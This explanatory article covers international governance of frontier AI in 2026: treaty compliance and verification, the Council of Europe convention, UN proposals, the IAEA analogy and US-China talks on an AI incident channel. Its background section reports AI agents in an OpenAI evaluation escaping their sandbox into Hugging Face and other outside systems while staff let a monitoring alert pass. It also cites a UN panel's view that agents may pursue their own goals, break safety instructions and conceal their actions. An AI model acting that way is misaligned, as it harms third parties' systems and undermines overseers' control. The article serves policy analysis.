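# Governance and treaty compliance for an international order on advanced AI

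## International order, treaties and the state of AI governance at the end of 2026

The international governance of advanced AI consists of the rules and institutions through which states try to manage AI systems whose effects cross borders. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At the end of 2026 the field consists mostly of national laws, voluntary commitments and diplomatic meetings. One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, but it is not yet in force. No treaty limits how powerful a system a state or company may build. The debate is about whether a treaty should set such a limit and what states would have to do to make it work.

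### How a treaty works

An international order consists of the settled rules, institutions and distribution of power that shape how states expect one another to act. Power is part of the definition because states cannot rely on a rule that the strongest states ignore. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Summit declarations and understandings between leaders are not treaties. A state usually becomes bound by a treaty in two steps. Its government first signs to show support, then ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, to give the state's consent. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

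Compliance is conduct that matches a treaty's obligations, whether or not the treaty caused it. A country that never wanted missiles can comply with a missile ban without changing its behavior, so a high rate of compliance is not enough to show that a treaty works. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties comply. Enforcement is action against a violator, such as withdrawing benefits, imposing sanctions or using force.

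The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, shows how these pieces follow one another. It obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to build no more. Each side then declared its missiles, launchers and sites in a list that it updated every six months. Inspectors visited the listed sites, counted the missiles against the list, watched their destruction and kept a permanent post at the gate of one factory in each country. Both governments also relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and similar tools for checking on others without entering their territory. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

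Judging violations and responding to them came much later and went badly. In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had tested a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Inspection rights had expired in 2001, so the finding rested on American intelligence, and Russia denied it. The two sides could argue the matter in a joint commission, but no independent body had the authority to rule on it. The United States restricted trade with Russian firms it linked to the missile, and left the treaty in August 2019.

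INF inspectors could visit only sites on the agreed lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites at another party's request. Both treaties deal with physical objects, and an AI treaty would need to count something else. The usual candidate is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure the total work of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a treaty could set a threshold, a stated level of compute or capability at which a duty begins. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risks and its developer takes on extra duties. Destruction, the main requirement of the INF Treaty, has no good equivalent for an open-weight model, because the developer has published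 the trained parameters and cannot recall the copies that others now run.

### Why advanced AI is a problem between states

An AI system with internet access can act on computers in any country, so a failure in one laboratory can do damage abroad. Advocates of international rules most often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Agents pursuing the benchmark got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes this as far beyond what the researchers intended.

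An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. Responders traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents also reached an environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name.

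In September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts appointed by the General Assembly, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It describes a default reading, that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, meaning a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. But it warned that a local failure could spread across national borders, and it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

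The case for a treaty depends heavily on which reading is right. American regulators could correct careless security at an American company alone, and Hugging Face is itself American. A fault in the training methods is harder to contain, because developers in other countries use similar methods and would remain exposed after one government had acted. There is less evidence of harm that has crossed a border. The clearest case is in Australia, where Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. However, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds that a government review found no access to sensitive personal data.

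Few governments have direct power over AI developers. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 put the American share of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at roughly 15%. Companies based in those two countries also build most frontier models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a report from Oxford, puts the European Union's share of world AI compute at 5% and concludes that mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to building frontier systems independently. Yet their public services and infrastructure are coming to depend on such systems. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, argues for an agreement open to all states mainly because countries without major laboratories are adopting AI in government services with no say over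 how developers build or release it.

Other countries' dependence on US AI had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. European leaders took the cut-off as a sign of their own weakness. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) links it to unease before a summit on 13 November, whose agenda included both "AI sovereignty" and cooperation on governance. That month, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for both European "strategic autonomy" in AI and an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels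 Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

A government that slows its own companies gains little safety if rivals carry on, and it may fall behind economically and militarily. It therefore has reason to prefer joint restraint to acting alone, but also reason to keep building in case the others cheat. The fear of falling behind can push states toward a treaty or away from one, depending largely on whether each can see what the others are doing.

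### The law that exists

Binding rules on frontier AI are national or, in the EU's case, regional. In a comparison reported by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University finds binding duties in California's law and the EU's AI Act, and a voluntary federal process under US Executive Order 14409. The US government has so far responded to the summer's incidents with voluntary measures too. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for handling cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. The US administration now refers to advanced AI in general as "super intelligence", as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes. Researchers normally reserve the term for AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, so an agreement with "superintelligence" in its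 title could cover advanced AI in general or only AI of that kind.

States have met often to discuss AI but have not yet produced law. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI executives joined the G7 leaders' talks at Évian and all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. There is no "Geneva" or "UN" AI treaty of 2026, although some web pages describe one. Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September, and in late November legislators were still urging the General Assembly to open negotiations.

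The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began work in 2019 on the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members helped draft it.

The convention adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to keep measures in place so that the development and use of AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions. Its principles include transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. People whose rights are significantly affected by a system must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and to lodge a complaint. Parties must also assess and reduce risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate",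 and must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban. The provisions focus on AI's effects on people's rights, and none limits the compute or capability of a system.

The duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party chooses whether to apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has chosen other measures, while Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the principles, which the EU does mainly through its AI Act.

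Three exemptions narrow the treaty further, two of them for defence and security. National defence is excluded altogether, and a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a blanket one and notes that, according to the official explanatory report, it applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so it could cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. "Blanket" is a slight overstatement, because the treaty provision assumes that such activities still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. But a government that regards its lead in frontier AI as a security interest could keep much of that work outside the Convention.

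The remaining exemption covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they reached Hugging Face, a stage the clause mostly exempts. A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because a test that reaches other people's computers could interfere with their rights. The Convention is not in force, so no one has had to decide whether the exemption applies.

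The follow-up mechanism in the Council of Europe's AI treaty is light compared with that of the INF Treaty. Each party reports on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, and sets up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, discusses problems, makes recommendations on interpretation and helps settle disputes amicably. There are no international inspectors and no penalties for violations, and a party can leave at three months' notice. This may be enough for a human rights treaty, where citizens and domestic courts can do part of the checking, but it would be a weak model for a limit on secret training runs.

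The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force in December 2026. On 23 October 2026, its entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Even if four more states had ratified in the last week of October, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027.

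While ratification is pending, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio covers in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls a treaty at this stage "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but so far mainly a signal in practice. Governments get credit for signing and put off changing their laws. Domestic procedure explains part of the delay. Governments may also be holding back because entry into force would start the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually shape shared expectations about what the treaty requires.

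Even full ratification of the treaty would leave frontier AI development without an international limit. China, which has the second-largest share of AI compute, has not signed. Because it took no part in the drafting, it could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and the parties would have to consent unanimously.

### Four views and five questions

Proposals for filling this gap fall into four broad groups. Some people want a United Nations body that would set standards for all states and check on them. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore this idea. Others would begin with a bargain between the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, and can point to the AI dialogue the two governments agreed on that month. A third group expects order to rest on American leadership, or on deterrence, in which each power holds back for fear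 of what its rivals would do to stop it. Those who consider the danger gravest want a treaty that halts or slows the most advanced AI.

Five questions divide them:

1. Can governments bind their own AI companies, on whose technology they increasingly depend?
2. Can anyone verify compliance when the forbidden activity is a computation inside a data centre?
3. Would states keep the treaty if breaking it promised a lasting lead over their rivals?
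4. Which existing institutions could do the work, and what powers would they need that they now lack?
5. Does the value of AI as a source of national power help a new order to form, or prevent it?

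## The case for a worldwide institution under the United Nations

Supporters of a worldwide institution first argue that a failure in one country's laboratory can harm other countries that had no say in its work. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, made this argument when he backed international oversight in September 2026. He wrote in a post, reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards will need international cooperation.

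Supporters of a worldwide institution under the United Nations want every state involved, partly for the sake of legitimacy. They expect governments to accept and apply rules more readily if they helped write them. Most governments have so far had little part in writing any. In 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives and found that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them developing countries, had no part in any of them. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, traces much of the pressure for a larger UN role to that figure.

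Wide membership also has a practical benefit, because a developer facing strict rules in thirty countries could rent a data centre in another country. This matters less today than it may later, since an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development. But better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of any given capability. Developers will therefore be able to train dangerous models in more places, and a treaty with few members will cover a smaller share of those places each year.

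Countries without large laboratories want a share of AI's benefits as well as protection. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, argued in comments on the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Elsewhere, AI can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that others designed without them in mind. In an assembly where each state has one vote, these countries can ask for training, computing resources and access to models in return for accepting limits.

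### The Call for Control

The best-known recent statement of this view came from Finland and Norway. On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at UN headquarters in New York. It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real-world systems, and makes three demands:

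- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
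- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Call's wording commits nobody to much. UN members need only "explore" an institution, and "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or merely publishing methods that national agencies use. The Call sets no limit on capability and no penalties, and its thresholds would trigger a meeting rather than a halt. The Straits Times notes that it does not openly propose slowing AI down. The Call also asks companies for "mandatory" testing, which only governments can impose. The text was probably kept vague so that many different governments would sign it.

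At publication, the Call had 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, although some reports refer to 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The other European states are Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The remaining states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and Brazil had not signed. The statement remains open to leaders of other countries.

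UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), he urged member states, in almost the same words as the Call, to explore the institution it describes. A few days earlier, he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. His support helps put the idea on the agenda, but only member states can create an institution or pay for it.

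Guterres paired his welcome with the UN Scientific Panel's brief on loss of human control, which came out the same day and warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The brief gives supporters a shared account of the danger, written by a body that UN members appointed. It strengthens the case for international action, but it is weaker evidence for this particular institution if the main cause was careless security, which is the panel's default interpretation.

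Some campaigners who share the signatories' fears consider the Call too slow. Anthony Aguirre (2026), writing in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, welcomed the week's appeals but asked every country to act immediately through its own laws. His proposals include mandatory licences to develop and release AI systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. Countries would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Supporters of a UN institution can agree with all of this, since an international standard has little effect until national law applies it, but they disagree with Aguirre about where governments should focus first.

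### China, Russia and the vote in the Second Committee

China also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but it focuses more on access. In 2024 it proposed a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries benefit from AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. According to the South China Morning Post, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said the resolution was meant to emphasise the UN's role as the "most inclusive organization". Mills describes the Xiong'an Vision, which China released in October 2026, as a call for more open-source cooperation so that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America get fair access to frontier AI and a say in the rules. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate policy and build capacity.

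China's other argument, made by Fu Cong, is that "some major powers" are trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, as CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports. The Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, with France in the chair. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China asked for restrictions and close cooperation.

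This position is largely self-interested, since a country that trails the United States in computing power does better in a forum where developing countries' votes count equally. That does not make the argument about inclusion wrong, and many governments with no stake in the rivalry make it too. When the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, asked for their "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* covers the debate.

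The harder problem is that control and access can conflict. The Call's signatories want evaluators to examine models before release and states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. China wants wider sharing of open-source AI, which nobody can withdraw if it turns out to be dangerous. The two aims conflict less if countries use models that stay on their developers' servers, but poorer countries would then depend on foreign companies that can cut them off. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed how quickly that can happen. A UN institution would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to publish, and the countries asking for access would have good reason to suspect that its decisions protect the leaders' market.

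This dispute came to a vote in November 2026. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, introduced a draft resolution on supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes all UN members. The draft's 13 points affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI and require respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses.

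The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to UN press release figures given in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. Brazil, India, China and Mexico voted in favour. The 79 countries in favour were a clear majority of those voting for or against, but only about two-fifths of UN members.

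The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun there. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus, while Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, dismissed these objections as pretexts for delay. He said the draft had won over countries that want to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them.

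The vote of 79 to 57 does not measure support for UN control of AI. Norway voted no two months after helping to launch the Call, and Canada and Australia, whose prime ministers had also signed it, opposed the draft too. A yes vote supported wider access and a larger UN role in discussion, not inspections or limits on frontier systems. Some delegations had narrower concerns. Mexico voted yes but asked for respect for the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because no one had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

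Leaving out military uses made the draft easier to support, but in a binding agreement it would create the same gap as the defence exemption in the Council of Europe's convention. 72news.ru notes that Russia has said it sees no need for further restrictions on military AI.

The draft still needs a vote in the full General Assembly, which was due to consider it in December 2026. News outlets had reported no vote by 4 December. The full Assembly usually confirms what its committees have passed, since the same states vote in both. If adopted, the resolution would only be a recommendation, because the General Assembly cannot bind states on such matters.

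The larger loss for supporters is the end of consensus. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. The Assembly also created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. But in February 2026 it had to vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members, and the result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Nine months later, 57 states opposed a text about supporting the same two bodies. Part of the increase in opposition was probably due to who drafted the text, which is consistent with the Western objections to procedure. But a treaty would be even harder to negotiate, because states would have to agree on duties as well as on who drafts them.

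### The analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Those who want a UN body that can verify compliance usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something similar for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The following month, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Mills also describes the institution in the Call as modelled on the IAEA, although the Call never mentions the agency.

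The argument from the IAEA to an AI agency needs four premises:

1. The dangerous activity depends on something physical and scarce that inspectors can count.
2. Governments control the people and companies that handle it.
3. Inspectors can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, so states can accept limits and still enjoy the technology.
4. The leading powers want the system enough to create it.

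The analogy is weakest on scarcity. Uranium is fairly common, but only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a weapon normally needs about 90%. Raising that share takes an industrial plant. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. Its inspectors can compare a plant's records with the material on site and ask what happened to any that is missing.

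The comparison does not hold for a trained model, because a thief can copy its parameters onto portable drives and leave the original in place. An inspector who finds the model where it should be cannot tell whether copies exist elsewhere. Supporters therefore apply the comparison to chips instead. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and only a few factories can make those chips. This approach works reasonably well for the creation of new frontier models but does not address models that already exist.

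The amount of compute that matters also changes, whereas twenty-five kilograms is still enough for a bomb, as it was decades ago. If researchers find a method that needs a tenth of the compute, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce what used to take 10²⁵, and it will fall below a threshold set at the old level. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and each reduction would bring more companies and ordinary research under inspection. States would need to give the agency power to make those changes without a new treaty each time.

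Private utilities own most American nuclear reactors, and IAEA agreements already cover commercial plants in many countries, which weakens the objection that companies build AI. The agency makes its agreements with governments, which then require operators to keep records and admit inspectors. A similar arrangement for AI would need domestic law, but no new principle. The main difference is that companies employ most of the people who understand frontier AI systems. Governments developed nuclear technology in secret and had their own experts before private firms entered the business. An AI inspectorate would have to hire from the companies or rely on what they choose to explain. The Call's demand for "sufficient access" for evaluators is a response to this problem.

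Peaceful and dangerous uses are also easier to separate with uranium than with AI. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and an inspector can measure the difference between that and weapons material. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, relies on this difference. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return keep their right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency could offer a similar exchange, with access to models and computing in return for restraint. But a model that finds software flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker. Inspectors would have to judge capabilities through tests, and developers and evaluators would argue about the results, which are less clear-cut than enrichment measurements.

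The political premise is the biggest difficulty for a plan that begins without the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to found the IAEA in 1957, and both later backed the NPT because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The treaty recognises them and three other countries as nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige these five to accept the inspections it requires of other members, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. An AI agency on those terms would inspect countries such as Finland and Kenya but not those where companies build most frontier models. To be useful, it would have to constrain the leading countries, which the IAEA was never set up to do. The INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, is a closer precedent in that respect, but it had to satisfy only two sides.

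The IAEA remains a good model for some of the work. It shows that states will let international staff into sensitive private facilities, and that a technical agency can keep working while its members quarrel. But inspection powers can develop slowly. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under IAEA safeguards, and the agency's board did not approve a model agreement for wider inspections until 1997.

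### A body without the two leading powers

Mills objects to the Call on the grounds that an institution without the leading AI developers would have little practical effect. He has a point, since the 20 states that signed have only a small share of the world's AI compute. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there. A government with that view has little reason to let other countries vote on what its companies may build.

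Supporters answer partly that membership can grow. Wong said that countries must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and bring in more states, and the Call is open to new signatories for the same reason. Nuclear history gives this some support, because the NPT was useful even before France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined in 1992. But the two strongest nuclear powers were members from the beginning. The precedent shows that a regime can work before its third or fourth most important member joins, but it doesn't show that one can work without the top two.

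Another answer is that developers outside the institution still want customers in member countries. Aguirre's proposal to exclude unsafe companies from national markets would work even if the companies' own governments refused to join. A developer that wanted to sell in Germany, Canada and Singapore would have to pass those countries' tests, and a common standard would save it from passing several different ones. The pressure would depend on how many large markets take part and whether they would give up the best models, which their own firms are coming to rely on. Market exclusion also wouldn't stop a company from training a powerful system and using it internally, and OpenAI's agents did their damage in July while still under evaluation.

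An institution without the United States and China could still agree on how to test models, collect incident reports, and train evaluators for governments that have none. It could not verify a limit on frontier training, because it would have no access to most of the data centres. Whether it would still be worthwhile depends on what one expects from it in the first few years. According to the Center on International Cooperation, groups of states with similar views are working together while Washington and Beijing pursue a limited arrangement for AI incidents and the UN builds up processes that every state can join. It suggests that these efforts might eventually come together at the UN.

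The NPT came about in roughly that way. American and Soviet negotiators first settled most of the text and presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Other states then won changes, including stronger promises on peaceful technology and disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. The treaty depended on the UN for wide support, but also on the two rivals deciding beforehand that they wanted a universal treaty.

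## The case for a bargain between the United States and China

The case for starting with the United States and China is that they dominate frontier AI. If either refused to hold its developers back, restraint by the other 191 UN members would achieve little.

Two parties should also find it easier to agree than 193. In a large group, each member can hope to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, and the most reluctant members often set the terms. With only two, each can watch the other closely and start racing again if it catches the other cheating. Li Yan (2026), in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, describes the present rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down alone for fear of losing ground in computing, military AI or industrial standards. Li heads research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations,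 a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security.

Supporters can also point out that nuclear arms control began between two rivals. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers without Britain, France or China, whose arsenals were small enough to leave for later. But the two sides were roughly equal by then, so neither gave up a lead by accepting a cap. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A cap today would either preserve the American lead or end it, depending on where negotiators set the cap.

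The models also spread beyond the two countries. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models. Chinese models went from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so copies would keep running whatever Beijing signed later. A bargain would therefore have to cover which models companies may publish as well as which they may train.

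### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks on AI began under Joe Biden. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but held no further round, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI, which would in effect restart the Geneva process. According to World Journal, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to develop best practices and keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. This was an easy place to begin, because keeping such models from terrorists or criminals doesn't weaken either government against the other.

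In September, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held about eight hours of talks in New York. They discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel in Washington days later, then met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments have put different amounts of this in writing:

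| Understanding | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | In writing | In writing |
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Washington, September 2026) | In writing, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | In writing, with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| A channel for AI incidents (Washington, September 2026) | In writing | In writing |
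| Use of the term "super intelligence" (Washington, September 2026) | In writing, as something both leaders agreed | Respects the American wording but keeps "AI" |
| Humans take part in major military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Spoken, in a television interview | Absent from the official account of the meeting |

None of these is a treaty. The September texts commit the two governments to exchange views and set up a channel, but they don't oblige either side to report anything. The texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. This difference matters little while both governments mean AI in general. China's foreign ministry avoided a quarrel by saying it "attaches importance" to the American position, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

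The military understanding is much less certain. Bessent gave two versions of it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that picked its own targets during an operation a general had approved would break the first rule but might satisfy the second.

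VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). These remarks are compatible with Bessent's account but too general to confirm it. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

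An agreement on human control needs to be detailed because commanders will be tempted to defer to AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without defined limits on which decisions stay with people, he expects officers under wartime pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person could then be involved in every decision and still exercise little judgement. The Lima statement covers only nuclear use, but it is firmer because it specifies one decision and both governments put it in writing.

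Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The summit had not taken place by 4 December.

### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but most of it still has to be built. Yang writes that, by several accounts, it amounts to an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, acknowledged that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

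Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before it could warn the other about them. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a state office, not to the federal officials who talk to Beijing. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, under rules written mainly for hacking and system failures. Either country could adapt its existing rules, though the United States would probably need a federal law or order.

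The two sides also need to agree on what an incident is. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, in the same VOA report, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is much better suited to accidents, since a government that has ordered an attack will not announce it. But the affected government often can't tell at first whether it is facing an accident or an attack, and this is the main reason to have a channel.

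Even with a shared definition, the two governments need a threshold for when one must notify the other. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold based on access would give earlier warning than one based on harm, which would be reached only after the damage was done, but it would also produce many more messages, some about trivial intrusions.

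Technical staff would then have to read the reports, judge them against the threshold and answer the other side's questions. Two senior officials can decide whether their countries trust each other's explanation, but they cannot give technical advice, such as which passwords a hospital should cancel. Triolo thinks the technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

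### A hotline or a disease alert

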